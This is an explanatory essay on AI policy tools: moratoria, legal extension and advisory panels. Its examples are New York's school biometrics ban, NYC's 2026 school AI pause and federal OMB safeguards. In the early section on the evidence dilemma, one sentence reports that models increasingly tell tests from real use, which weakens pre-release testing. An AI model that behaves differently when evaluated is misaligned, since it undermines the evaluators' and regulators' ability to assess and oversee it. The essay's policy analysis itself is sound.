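# Managing risks from powerful AI: restricting government use, extending existing law and convening expert bodies

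## The three instruments and the problem of acting before the evidence is in

AI policy consists of the laws, orders and institutions governments use to try to limit the harm from artificial intelligence while keeping its benefits. The harms have little in common and include biased decisions about jobs and loans, faked images, mass surveillance, and help for people who attack computer networks or want to build biological weapons. The rules are just as scattered. US state lawmakers alone introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer on where and how governments can intervene.

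A government can act without a comprehensive AI law. It decides which AI tools its own staff may use, it already has many laws on injury, privacy and trade, and it can ask specialists for advice at any time.

A *use restriction* is a rule that stops or limits public bodies' use of an AI system. In 2023, for example, the US Space Force told its staff to temporarily stop using generative AI (systems that produce text or images) because of security worries. A use restriction that is meant to be temporary, usually while someone gathers evidence, is a *moratorium*. Other restrictions have no end date, such as several American cities' bans on facial recognition by their police.

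*Legal extension* means applying law written for other things to AI, through amendment, official interpretation or court rulings. A common example is a lawyer who files a brief containing citations invented by a chatbot. Lawyers already had a duty to check their citations, and it applies whether a citation comes from a legal database or a language model.

An *expert advisory body* is a group of specialists that a government appoints to inform it but gives no power to make rules. Many US states have recently set up these bodies to study how automation will affect their economies, and most states have not yet gone further on that subject.

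The main alternative is a dedicated statute. The best known is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in June 2024. As Fischer describes it in *Regulatory Tipping Point* (2026), the Act sets duties according to four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal). These duties fall on "providers", who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and on "deployers", who use one in their work. A licensing regime is stricter because nobody may proceed without permission. Some researchers want licences for training any model that takes more than a set amount of computing power, similar to the licensing used in aerospace and nuclear energy. A statute can bind private companies across a whole economy, which a use restriction cannot do, but it takes years and its drafters have to settle on definitions early. The Commission's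 first draft came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and in July 2025 forty-five large European companies asked for a two-year pause on the strictest requirements.

### Too early or too late

All of these measures face the same timing problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), already used the term and attributed the problem to the speed and unpredictability of AI advances. The UN's scientific panel on AI has also described the problem in its own terms.

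A government that waits for more evidence may still end up with poor evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

The problem is much older than today's AI. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described it in 1980, and people usually call it the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's development, when control is still possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

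Collingridge worried that the technology would become entrenched as people built their habits, businesses and infrastructure around it, until it was too hard to change. The AI version is similar but adds a second worry, that a bad rule will become entrenched. The EU's record can be read as an example of both. Fischer argues that its 2018 data protection law may have come too late to restrain companies whose business already depended on collecting personal data, and that the AI Act was an attempt not to repeat the mistake. The companies asking for a pause thought that this time the EU had acted before it could say clearly what compliance meant.

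Collingridge also proposed a way out of the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that most people who cite the dilemma neglect it. Since nobody can predict the consequences, he argued, decision-makers should prefer choices they can correct. He defined "control cost" as the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken, and advised keeping it low by choosing small units over huge ones, limiting fixed costs and keeping several options open. His cautionary cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle, all of which were slow to build and expensive to abandon. The same advice applies to rules, since a twelve-month order to one government office is much easier to undo than an agency with a thousand inspectors.

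He said less about who should take part in making corrections. Genus and Stirling note that he gave no method for working out in advance who counts as affected by a technology, or for ensuring that these people have any influence once they are included.

### One purchase, three instruments

Suppose a city buys a system that scores benefit claims. The *developer*, a software company, built it from ten years of past claims, some of which turned out to contain errors or fraud. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, is the city's benefits office. Every new claim gets a score from 0 to 100, and the office holds back payment on any claim above 80 until an investigator has looked at it. After a few months, people with irregular working hours complain that the office holds back their payments far more often than other people's. Nobody outside the company has tested whether they are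 right.

The council could order the office to stop using the scores for a year. This would be an *ex ante* rule, meaning one that acts before harm, or at least before more of it. Licences and compulsory testing before release are also ex ante rules. The wording of the order matters a lot because it determines who bears the *burden of proof*, the duty to show that a system is safe or that it is harmful. Whoever bears it loses when evidence is missing. Suppose nobody does any research during the year. The system stays off if scoring may resume only once the office has shown that the error rate is similar for all groups of claimants, but it comes back on if scoring resumes unless somebody has shown discrimination. What a rule allows when the deadline passes without a decision is its *default at expiry*, which deserves at least as much attention as the length of the pause.

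The same choice exists for the most advanced models. Some approaches in the *International AI Safety Report* trigger protective measures when new evidence of risk appears, while others require the developer to produce evidence of safety before release. Such evidence can take the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Bengio and colleagues list safety cases among current methods, but point out that there is no established way to check a developer's own judgement of acceptable risk before release. A team of testers finding no problems also doesn't prove that the risk is low.

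Alternatively, the city could leave the system running and rely on existing law. Suppose a diabetic claimant loses a month's payment, cannot afford insulin and ends up in hospital. She can sue, leaving aside the immunities that protect many public bodies. Her remedy comes after the harm (*ex post*), and she bears the burden of proof.

How much she has to prove depends on the kind of liability. Under *negligence*, she has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, for example that the company never checked the scores for people with irregular hours although it had the data to do so. Under *strict liability* for defective products, she has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, however careful the company was. This helps her a good deal, since the evidence about care is in the company's files. But the court still has to decide whether a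 score of 83 for an honest claimant is a defect or the sort of wrong guess that any statistical system occasionally makes. She also has to show that the score led to her hospitalization, even though an office made the decision to hold payments for a month.

Legislators can adjust these duties without writing a new liability system. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in May 2024, borrowed the language of negligence law and required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to guard against algorithmic discrimination. A 2025 California law stops defendants from avoiding responsibility by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Governments disagree about whether existing law, with or without such changes, is enough for AI.

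Liability can also prevent some harm, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to test. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore class it as partly preventive. Their more important point, at least for the city, is that developers bear the initial cost of preventive rules and usually pass it on to customers, whereas after-the-fact remedies leave victims to bear the loss while they find a lawyer and wait. Such remedies are especially poor protection for people who live on benefits and whose individual losses are too small to be worth a lawsuit.

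That makes a decent case for the moratorium, but the moratorium also has drawbacks. If the scores were speeding up honest claims, honest claimants now wait longer, and the human investigators who take over have biases of their own. Preventive rules also require someone to guess the harm in advance. Curl and Rozenshtein think these rules are most valuable where harm is fast or irreversible, and expect any workable regime to need both preventive rules and rules that apply after harm occurs.

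Finally, the council could appoint a panel of, say, a statistician, a welfare lawyer and a former caseworker, and ask for a report in six months. The report would bind no one, and the scoring would continue unless the council had also ordered a pause. Neither the company nor the claimants would have to prove anything. But the panel might produce the evidence that both the moratorium and the lawsuit lack, provided it can get access to the company's data.

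Collingridge thought experts tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations that commissioned them, so he would have wanted to know who pays the panel. He also warned of fields in which one authority dominates. His example was Robert Kehoe, the leading expert on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge recommended expecting experts to disagree and letting them do so openly, which supports having a mixed panel and publishing its reasoning.

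### When the system has no single task

The scoring system is an easy case because it does one thing. *General-purpose AI* is a model that can do many kinds of tasks, and a *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers spent a decade building tools for single-task systems, and that several assumptions behind those tools fail for general-purpose ones.

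A single-task system is easier to test than a language model. Developers train a single-task system on examples with known answers and keep some back for testing. To check the benefit scores, a tester runs the system on old claims whose outcome the office already knows and counts the mistakes. The test has a clear target, it covers the kind of claims the system will process, and a second tester can repeat it. Developers train a language model to predict missing or following words in large amounts of text, so testers have no particular job to mark it against. They use collections of exam-like questions instead, but Wang and colleagues think the link between those results and performance on real tasks is often tenuous. The model's behaviour can change again depending on how people prompt it or retrain it for their own purposes (fine-tuning).

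This matters for the burden of proof. It is reasonable to require a vendor to show that its benefit scores are fair, but showing that a general-purpose model is safe for whatever anyone might do with it is close to impossible. A rule that demands this will either block the model or produce paperwork that doesn't establish its safety. Wang and colleagues make a related criticism of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. They argue that much of the answer depends on what users and other companies later do with the model.

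Use restrictions also have problems, because they can be too narrow or too broad. If the city bans "automated scoring of claims", a caseworker might still paste a claim into a general chatbot and ask whether it looks suspicious. The ban may not cover this use, which its drafters didn't foresee. But if the council bans the chatbot altogether, the office can't use it to translate letters either.

A developer is harder to hold liable when it is far removed from how its model is used. Courts mostly limit liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen. The company that built the benefit scorer knew what it was for, but the developer of a general model may never have heard of the city. Wang and colleagues compare such developers to telephone makers, who are not usually held liable for crimes that people plan over the phone. Product liability lets an injured person hold every firm in the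 chain of sale liable and leave them to divide the bill, but under the American "component parts doctrine" the supplier of a part is generally liable only if the part itself was defective or the supplier had a substantial role in building it into the product. That rule works for a car brake, but once another firm has fine-tuned a model, nobody can cleanly separate the original part from the finished product, which makes lawsuits longer and more expensive.

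General-purpose models also involve areas of law that hardly mattered for scoring systems, including copyright, defamation and the control of biological and chemical weapons. Each area has its own specialists, who differ in how much proof they require before acting. An advisory panel suited to disputes about benefits would be of little use on pathogens.

Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that rules should generally be based on how AI is used and the consequences, not on technical features such as a model's size or the computing power used to build it. Rules based on technical features go out of date and encourage people to find ways around them. They give the example of European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers responded by using chemicals and radiation to cause mutations, which may be as risky or riskier.

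For benefit claims this seems right. It is less convincing for the gravest risks, because a rule about proper use will not stop someone who uses a model to design a pathogen. The paper allows for this objection by accepting technical rules as a last resort, where rules about use are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. For cases like the pathogen, it proposes looking at the whole route from intention to harm, including the laboratory supplies an attacker needs, and asking which obstacles AI removes. It also holds the large developers responsible, because there are few of them and they keep a good deal of control over what they release.

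### Where in the chain a rule can bite

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the route from computer chip to harm into seven stages and ask what a rule can achieve at each.

| Stage | Example of a rule | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and makers | Export controls on advanced chips | Medical research loses access along with weapons work |
| Cloud computing providers | Identity checks on foreign customers | Customers can move to providers elsewhere |
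| Data suppliers | Consent before collecting biometric data | Developers can get data from other jurisdictions |
| Model developers | Published safety plans and incident reports | "Safe enough" is hard to define |
| Companies that build applications | Illinois's ban on AI therapy chatbots | Some products fall between regulators |
| Platforms such as marketplaces and social networks | Labels on AI-generated content | Platforms often cannot tell AI from human activity |
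| End users, including government offices | A human sign-off on important decisions | People may approve whatever the machine suggests |

Rules near the top of the table are blunt, because a chip can serve any purpose. Rules near the bottom can be precise, but somebody has to watch what a very large number of people do. (The city's benefits office, a deployer in the sense used above, belongs in the last row here.)

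A use restriction applies at the bottom of the table, where the government is the user. It can also affect higher rows, since companies compete to meet the standards that public buyers set, but that depends on how much the government buys. Extending existing law can affect almost any row, from export law for chips to liability for developers and negligence claims against users. An advisory body has no effect on any row until someone with power takes its advice.

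To choose between rows, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest starting from an old principle of injury law, that whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost should be responsible for it. In the city, that is probably the benefits office. It could send an investigator within two days or keep paying while it checks, and either would have let the diabetic claimant get her insulin. The principle narrows the argument but doesn't settle it, because the company could reply that this only hides a bad score, and the claimants could reply that the company should have tested it.

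They also stress enforcement. The certainty of getting caught deters people far more than the size of the penalty, so a modest rule whose breaches are easy to spot may do more than a severe one that nobody can check. An office can prove that it has removed a scoring system from its computers, but it would have a harder time proving that no caseworker has a chatbot on a private phone.

### Five questions for any measure

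Measures that sound alike in a press release can turn out to be very different, and five questions bring most of the differences out.

1. What power did the government use? An instruction to its own staff needs no vote in parliament, and the next administration can withdraw it just as easily.
2. Whom does the measure bind? The answer is often narrower than the headline, and for an advisory body it is nobody.
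3. Who must prove what? This includes what happens if no one produces any proof at all.
4. When does it end? A date is only half an answer without the default at expiry.
5. What happened? The benefits office may have stopped using the scores, or it may have renamed them, and the text of the order will not tell anyone which.

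## Pausing AI in New York schools while it is studied

New York State and New York City have each paused some uses of AI in schools. In December 2020 the state barred every school from using facial recognition, fingerprint readers and other tools that identify people by their bodies, so that officials could study them first. That pause ended in September 2023, when the state's Education Commissioner banned facial recognition indefinitely and let schools decide whether to use the other tools. In September 2026 New York City, which runs the country's largest school district, barred its younger pupils from using generative AI for one school year. The city's pause is still in effect.

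### Lockport's cameras

In 2016, Lockport, a district of eight schools in western New York, applied for state money to buy a facial recognition system. The money came from a fund that lawmakers had created for classroom technology and later opened to security equipment. TIME reported that the system cost $1.4 million. It had 300 cameras, according to *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings* (Foss, 2023).

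In *Shultz v New York State Educ. Dept* (2021), a state trial court, the Supreme Court, Albany County, described how the district's facial recognition system worked. The cameras measured every face that came into view. Software compared the measurements with a database of people the district considered a threat, none of them students, and sent any match to school officials, who checked it. Comparing one face with a whole list is called one-to-many matching, unlike the one-to-one matching a phone uses to unlock, which compares a face only with its owner's.

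The state Education Department spent two years asking Lockport for privacy changes. In November 2019 it wrote that, with a few more revisions, its concerns about student data "appear to be addressed". Lockport switched the system on in January 2020. Local parents who sued the department that June said Lockport had not made those revisions.

The parents relied on an existing New York statute that protects student data. The department had accepted the district's position that the system would create no such data, but the parents said the department had misunderstood the technology. Their argument was worth testing, because the cameras had to measure students' faces before the software could determine that the students were not on the list. The governor signed a moratorium on 22 December 2020, Lockport stopped using the system, and in August 2021 the judge dismissed the case as moot because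 the parents now had what they had asked for. The pause gave them a quick win but left schools without a ruling that might have guided them on other camera systems.

People also disagreed about how well the system worked. New York Focus reported that an audit publicised by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) found the algorithm 16 times more likely to misidentify Black women than white men. The vendor strongly disputed press reports that it had misled the district about accuracy (Lieberman, 2020, *New York Banned Facial Recognition in Schools. Will Other States Follow?*). Jim Shultz, the lead plaintiff, later testified that the system, which was also supposed to spot guns, had mistaken a broom for one. The Security Industry Association, the industry's trade group, said in *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023) that the cameras had correctly flagged several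 barred visitors, including sex offenders, in the few months they ran before the pandemic. These few incidents were not much to base a statewide policy on, which was a decent reason to order a study.

### A pause that outlived its date

The moratorium applied to private schools as well as public ones, so it was broader than most use restrictions. It covered any automated tool that helps verify identity from physical or behavioural traits, including fingerprints, voice and gait. Schools could still fingerprint job applicants, and could identify employees if the employees or their union had agreed in writing.

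The statute, published on the New York State Senate's *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools* page, prohibits the technology until 1 July 2022 or until the Education Commissioner authorises it, "whichever occurs later". The Commissioner may not authorise anything until the state's Office of Information Technology Services has published a report on twelve topics, including false matches, data breaches, cost and whether the tools make schools safer. The law sets no deadline for the report, so the pause had to last at least 18 months but had no fixed end. When July 2022 passed without a report, officials had missed no legal deadline and the tools stayed off. The Albany court had already read the law this way in 2021, and Lockport agreed.

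So the burden of proof fell on anyone who wanted the technology. Senator Brian Kavanagh, one of the law's sponsors, said in the New York State Assembly's *Landmark Moratorium on Facial Recognition Technology in Schools Signed into Law* that officials would have to "vouch for it before any young people are subjected to it". Although the study had not started, he added that he expected officials to find the technology neither necessary nor appropriate.

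The state held a virtual public hearing in October 2022, three months after the date in the statute. GovTech's *New York Study of Biometric Tech in Schools Nears Completion* covered the testimony, which lasted 24 minutes according to New York Focus. Shultz told New York Focus that officials asked the speakers no questions, while the technology office said it had met every legal requirement. The New York State Education Department's *State Education Department Statement* (2023) announced the finished report on 7 August 2023, more than two and a half years into the pause.

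The delay hurt some schools, though not the officials. According to the Security Industry Association, more than 40 districts had been using biometric tools before the law, for things like lunch accounts, bus check-in and giving out medication. Nobody had sued over lunch accounts, but schools had to stop using biometrics for them too because the legislature had written one definition for everything.

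Enforcement was also uneven. In March 2021 the Education Department's privacy officer told schools to stop at once, but her memo, Akinyemi (2021), *Regarding Chapter 2 of the Laws of 2021*, only repeated the legal definition and named no products. Vendors were selling camera packages with an "Appearance Search" function, which uses facial features to find the same person across hours of footage, even after a change of clothes. New York Focus found nearly 20 districts that had applied for state money to buy such systems, whose legality was unclear. The NYCLU's *NY is Ignoring the Ban on Facial Recognition in Schools* reports that the state's own grant board had approved at least sixteen proposals with products from one such vendor, Avigilon. A district could therefore lose its canteen fingerprint readers by obeying the law while another received a state grant for cameras that search by face.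 A consultant told New York Focus that officials did reject some plans, but the state had not audited what schools were using.

### From "may outweigh" to a ban

The August 2023 report drew on published research, consultation and a survey of more than 1,000 people. It found that the risks of facial recognition in schools "may outweigh the benefits". According to K-12 Dive, the report found little real-world evidence that these systems prevent violence, and cited research showing that 70% of school shooters between 1980 and 2019 were current students. It also warned that false matches are more common for several groups, including children and people of colour.

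Politicians described the report's finding more strongly. Monica Wallace, who had proposed the moratorium, said in the New York State Assembly's *Assemblymember Wallace* statement that the report found the risks and potential harms "far outweigh any potential benefits", and that the ban followed its recommendation. Some press reports also left out the "may". The Security Industry Association replied that the report had never recommended prohibiting facial recognition. The trade group seems to be right on this point, since the report advised schools to be cautious and left some uses to local judgement.

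The Commissioner's order of 27 September 2023 is more careful than Wallace's statement. In it, the New York State Education Department (2023) says that the concerns "are not outweighed by the claimed benefits" at this time, because there is so little information about cases where the technology helped prevent violence. This lack of evidence justifies a ban only if supporters of the technology carry the burden of proof, as they did under the 2020 law.

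By that standard, the evidence supports the state's decision on cameras that look for dangerous intruders. If 70% of shooters were current students, a system like Lockport's, which keeps students out of its database, could at best have caught those among the other 30% whom somebody had already put on the list. The state weighed that small and unproven benefit against a permanent scan of every child's face. The evidence does not establish Wallace's stronger claim. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association told Foss that unequal error rates were "mostly a solved problem" in the newest products. He speaks for the companies that sell them, so his word doesn't settle the question, but a test of current products would have been more useful than an argument about old studies.

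The order also went further than the report by banning facial recognition even for one-to-one matching and administrative uses. According to Newsday, the report saw benefits in one-to-one matching, such as letting a small child open an iPad without having to remember a password, and said local agencies should decide about it. Campus Safety's *New York Lifts Ban on Most Biometrics in Schools* (2023) quotes the report as saying that administrative uses carry "likely lower risks". The Commissioner kept only the old exception for identifying employees who have agreed in writing or through their union. The order doesn't explain why it covers uses like opening an iPad, though a broad ban is easier to enforce than one with many exceptions, particularly after the trouble with Avigilon.

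Schools may now decide to use fingerprint readers after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. This makes sense, because the order calls the concerns about them minimal and the report treated them as less risky than facial recognition, partly because it is harder to take someone's fingerprint without their knowledge than to film their face. It is odder that schools may decide on iris scans, voice, gait and even DNA in the same way. The order describes the risks of these as unknown because schools hardly use them, yet missing evidence led to a ban on facial recognition. A camera can also record how a child walks from across a playground without consent, just as it can scan a face.

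The ban lasts until a Commissioner issues a new order, so in principle it is easy to reverse, but no one is required to review it. A bill in the New York State Senate would remove the expiry clause from the 2020 law and so permanently prohibit biometric tools in general.

### The city's one-year pause

New York City's mayor and schools chancellor imposed the moratorium as school policy, without new legislation. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) announced it on 2 September 2026, about a week before classes began. For the 2026–27 school year, pupils from the programme for two-year-olds up to eighth grade (about age 14) may not use software with "student-facing" generative AI, meaning AI that pupils use directly. This affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the system. Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are banned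 in every grade. The city also introduced screen-time limits the same day.

New York City had already blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, a few weeks after Los Angeles did, but its chancellor at the time dropped the ban within months. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts this history and reports that Los Angeles announced a new pause in the same week as New York. In March 2026, New York had issued permissive guidance that sorted uses of AI into traffic-light categories. Parents organised against it, and 29 of the 51 members of the City Council signed a letter criticising it, according to *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (GovTech, 2026). The chancellor, Kamar Samuels, later admitted that the March policy had "missed the mark".

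The exemptions are fairly wide. Pupils with disabilities keep the assistive technology in their individual education plans, which the law requires anyway, and children learning English keep translation tools. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade, monitor behaviour or decide who moves up a year. High schools have more freedom. Their students on career courses can use AI tools under supervision, and up to 50,000 high school students can join one of five pilots. All high school students also take two 45-minute lessons on AI.

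| Pilot | What students do with it | Time per student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and using evidence from a text | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Maths problems with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week |
| Brisk Teaching | Practice on texts or videos the teacher has chosen | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Assignments with small AI apps, including checks for bias | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term |
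| Intel AI-Ready Schools | A semester-long project on a community problem | One class period a week |

The city also promised to review every technology tool in its schools and to bar those that are not "mission-critical to learning". In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), the mayor said that the city would remove more than 38 products or turn off their AI features, and an adviser said that Amira, a reading tutor, was one of those whose AI would be turned off. The broader review will be harder. New York City Public Schools says that its existing approval process checks only data privacy and security, and that it still has to build the capacity to judge whether a tool is biased or helps students learn.

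Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that schools opened with details of the policy missing, including which tools it affected. By late October, Chalkbeat had obtained the list (*NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools*, 2026). It included a chatbot the Education Department had developed itself, and some companies said their products did not belong on it. A list is still better than the state's approach, because a principal can look up a product name much more easily than apply a legal definition.

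A new body, the Technology in Schools Coalition, will assess the moratorium and the pilots and report in April 2027. It is only loosely an expert body, since it has seats for students, parents, teachers, unions, advocates and elected officials as well as specialists. In the city's announcement, Robert Carroll, a state legislator with a similar bill of his own, and Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, said they would serve on what appears to be this panel. In late October, more than six weeks into the school year, the department still said on its website that it "is forming" the coalition and named no members there. If the panel had started work on 1 November, it would have had only five months before April.

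### What the pilots can show

The mayor justified the pause by saying that he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research paid for by companies that stand to profit. He promised to spend the year studying the question. But the pilots take place in high schools, so they do not include the children the ban covers.

A good result for Edia would show that some teenagers can learn algebra with 20 minutes of supervised coaching a week. It would be weak evidence about a seven-year-old who is learning to read by reading aloud to a tutor like Amira, because the teenager already has the basic skills that the city fears AI will keep younger children from developing. A bad result wouldn't apply well to younger children either. Students also spend very little time on these tools. A student who uses Quill for 15 minutes a week spends nine hours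 on it over a 36-week year, and will have spent at most about seven by the time the coalition reports. The effect of so little use could easily be impossible to separate from the effects of everything else that happens in a school year, and slow harms such as growing reliance on AI would probably not show up at all.

Another problem is that high schools apply to join the pilots, which will therefore tend to attract keen principals and teachers whose classes might have improved anyway. The chancellor promised "real monitoring built in from day one", but in late October the department was still developing "a limited evaluation plan".

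The ban could provide evidence about younger children, but the city made its effects hard to measure. It removed the tools from every school at once, leaving no similar group of pupils who kept them. It also changed the rules on screen time on the same day, so if reading scores rise next summer, nobody will know whether less AI or fewer tablets caused the rise. Los Angeles would have been a natural comparison, but it has paused AI too.

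A better study would assign the tool by lottery. Suppose sixty middle schools volunteer to try a writing tool. The city picks thirty at random to use it, and the other thirty teach the same lessons without it. In June every pupil writes an essay by hand, without the tool. Because the schools were chosen at random, a clear gap between the groups probably comes from the tool. The essay must be unaided because a tool can improve the work pupils do with it even if they learn nothing. A second essay the following winter would show whether the effect lasts. Researchers should also record how long pupils actually spend on the tool, what tools they use at home, and how results differ for children with disabilities or those learning English.

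This would require an exception to the moratorium, and Carroll has praised the policy for not "experimenting on children with rapidly evolving technology". That's a reasonable worry, especially for the youngest. But schools had already been experimenting on children by using these products for years without measuring much. The city could easily have learned a good deal by switching off Amira in half of its schools in September and in the rest in January. It can still compare reading scores over time between schools that used the tutor heavily last year and schools that never had it. The screen-time limits apply to both groups, so they would distort this comparison less, although they will have a larger effect on schools with many tablets.

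### Too short, or too strict

Many who campaigned for the pause think one year is too short. *Mamdani to New York City kids* (Gioino, 2026) reports that more than 250 experts and advocates asked for five years in April, and that the Council majority later asked for two. One campaigner, Leonie Haimson, pointed out that schools took more than ten years to ban phones. The mayor responds that he can extend the policy if the evidence supports it.

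The state's experience supports the campaigners on timing. The state took over two and a half years to produce a report based mainly on existing research and consultation, while the city's coalition has a few months to assess a live policy. Still, a second year would help only if someone used it to run a proper study. Two years of the current pilots would produce more data, but only about high schools.

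Critics on the other side argue that children will fall behind. More than 250 chief executives have signed a letter calling for computer science and AI teaching in every American high school, and Julie Samuels wants high school students to have more than an hour a week with AI career tools. Neither demand has much to do with the moratorium, which stops at eighth grade. The investor Bill Ackman does address younger children, promoting Alpha School, a private network with a Manhattan campus that uses AI tutoring for two hours a day and charges close to $65,000 a year. Alpha says its students rank in the top 1 to 2% nationally, but it does not have to report results to the state, and families who can pay that much are not typical.

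The best argument against the ban comes from the city's own defence of its high school pilots. The department says that AI practice tools let a teacher concentrate on one small group while the others get help "that a worksheet cannot provide". Fourth-grade teachers also use small groups and worksheets, so the same argument applies to their classes. The city replies that younger children need to struggle with problems and deal with people, and that the exemptions cover those who need the technology. This may well be right, but it is a judgement about child development that the high school pilots won't test.

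Both camps also have to account for homework, because the policy does nothing about students using chatbots at home. When a reporter raised this, the chancellor offered only support for teachers and conversations with parents. Hidalgo (2026) notes in *NYC's DOE AI Ban* that the announcement includes AI lessons only for high schools, so a seventh grader may use AI every evening without being taught about it in class.

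### When the year runs out

The mayor calls the moratorium "a finite one-year policy" and says the city will extend or amend it depending on what it learns. The published policy covers 2026–27 and contains no rule for the following September. Read literally, it lets the prohibition lapse if nobody acts. But the 38 products would not return automatically, because each would still have to pass the review of tools, whose tests of learning value do not exist yet. The reading tutor could therefore still be unavailable in September 2027, even if the moratorium had ended. The coalition's advice won't settle this either, since the city is free to ignore it.

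The state and the city have chosen nearly opposite defaults, and some people benefit from delay under each. Under the state's rule, opponents of facial recognition could get what they wanted by waiting, and the office writing the report had no reason to hurry. If the city's pause lapses, vendors and principals keen to use AI benefit when the coalition fails to agree. A government can partly avoid the choice by letting use continue under set safeguards, as US federal agencies do, but someone must then check the safeguards.

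When a pause is the right tool, the default should depend on which mistake is harder to undo. A child cannot replace a face after a data breach, so it was sensible to keep Lockport's cameras off until somebody made a case for them. Applying the same rule to a fingerprint reader in the lunch queue was much less sensible. To be both cautious and quick, the legislature could have let the fingerprint ban expire in July 2022 while continuing the facial recognition ban, and set a due date for the report.

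Most classroom AI falls between the two. Losing a useful tutor for another year harms a child who struggles with reading, as does a year with a bad one, but schools can correct either mistake if they measure results. The city could publish its default now, before the April report. The default might be that from September 2027 a tool can return to a grade once an independent study has found that it benefits children of that age, and that the city will pay for the studies so that companies don't have to.

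## The US federal rule that agencies meet safeguards or stop

The US federal government gave its agencies until 3 April 2026, a year in all, to put safeguards around their riskiest AI systems, and told them to stop using any that still fell short. Agencies could keep their systems running in the meantime, whereas New York switched tools off while officials studied them. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, reported safeguards for 90 systems and withdrew four. Other agencies decided that some of their systems didn't need the safeguards after all, and several large departments published no update.

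The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, set the rule in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo usually cited as M-25-21. A 2020 statute required OMB to issue such guidance. The memo binds only federal agencies. It excludes national security systems, and the intelligence agencies don't have to follow the safeguards. It also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a system without safeguards cannot use the memo to sue.

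### What the memo requires

The safeguards apply only to *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to jobs, housing, credit and government services. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision.

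The memo presumes fifteen kinds of use to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, matching faces for law enforcement, detecting benefit fraud and hiring federal staff. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, a senior post that every agency must fill. That officer can reverse the decision at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons. But the presumption is weaker than it looks, because both it and the definition cover only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. An official can therefore rebut the presumption by denying that the AI plays that role.

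An agency with a high-impact system must follow seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Room for manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for results expected in real use and plan how to reduce risks | Without access to the model, it can query the system or have the vendor run test data |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights | The independent reviewer works for the same agency |
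| Monitoring | Keep testing for harm and for changes in performance | "Where feasible" |
| Operator training | Teach staff to interpret the output and manage its risks | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Keep people accountable and build in a fail-safe | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Offer a timely human review to people affected | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | "Where appropriate" |

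Pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and they are limited in scale and duration, though OMB set no numerical limit for either. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable.

The chief AI officer can also waive individual practices for a particular system by finding in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must stop using any other high-impact system that lacks a required practice until the problem is fixed.

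The rule is strict on paper, but each agency judges its own compliance. An agency must prove that a system it wants to use meets the safeguards, and stop using the system if it hasn't done so by the deadline. The same agency chooses the system's label, runs and reviews the tests, and grants its own waivers. OMB can ask for the paperwork, but the memo doesn't require OMB to approve anything and sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

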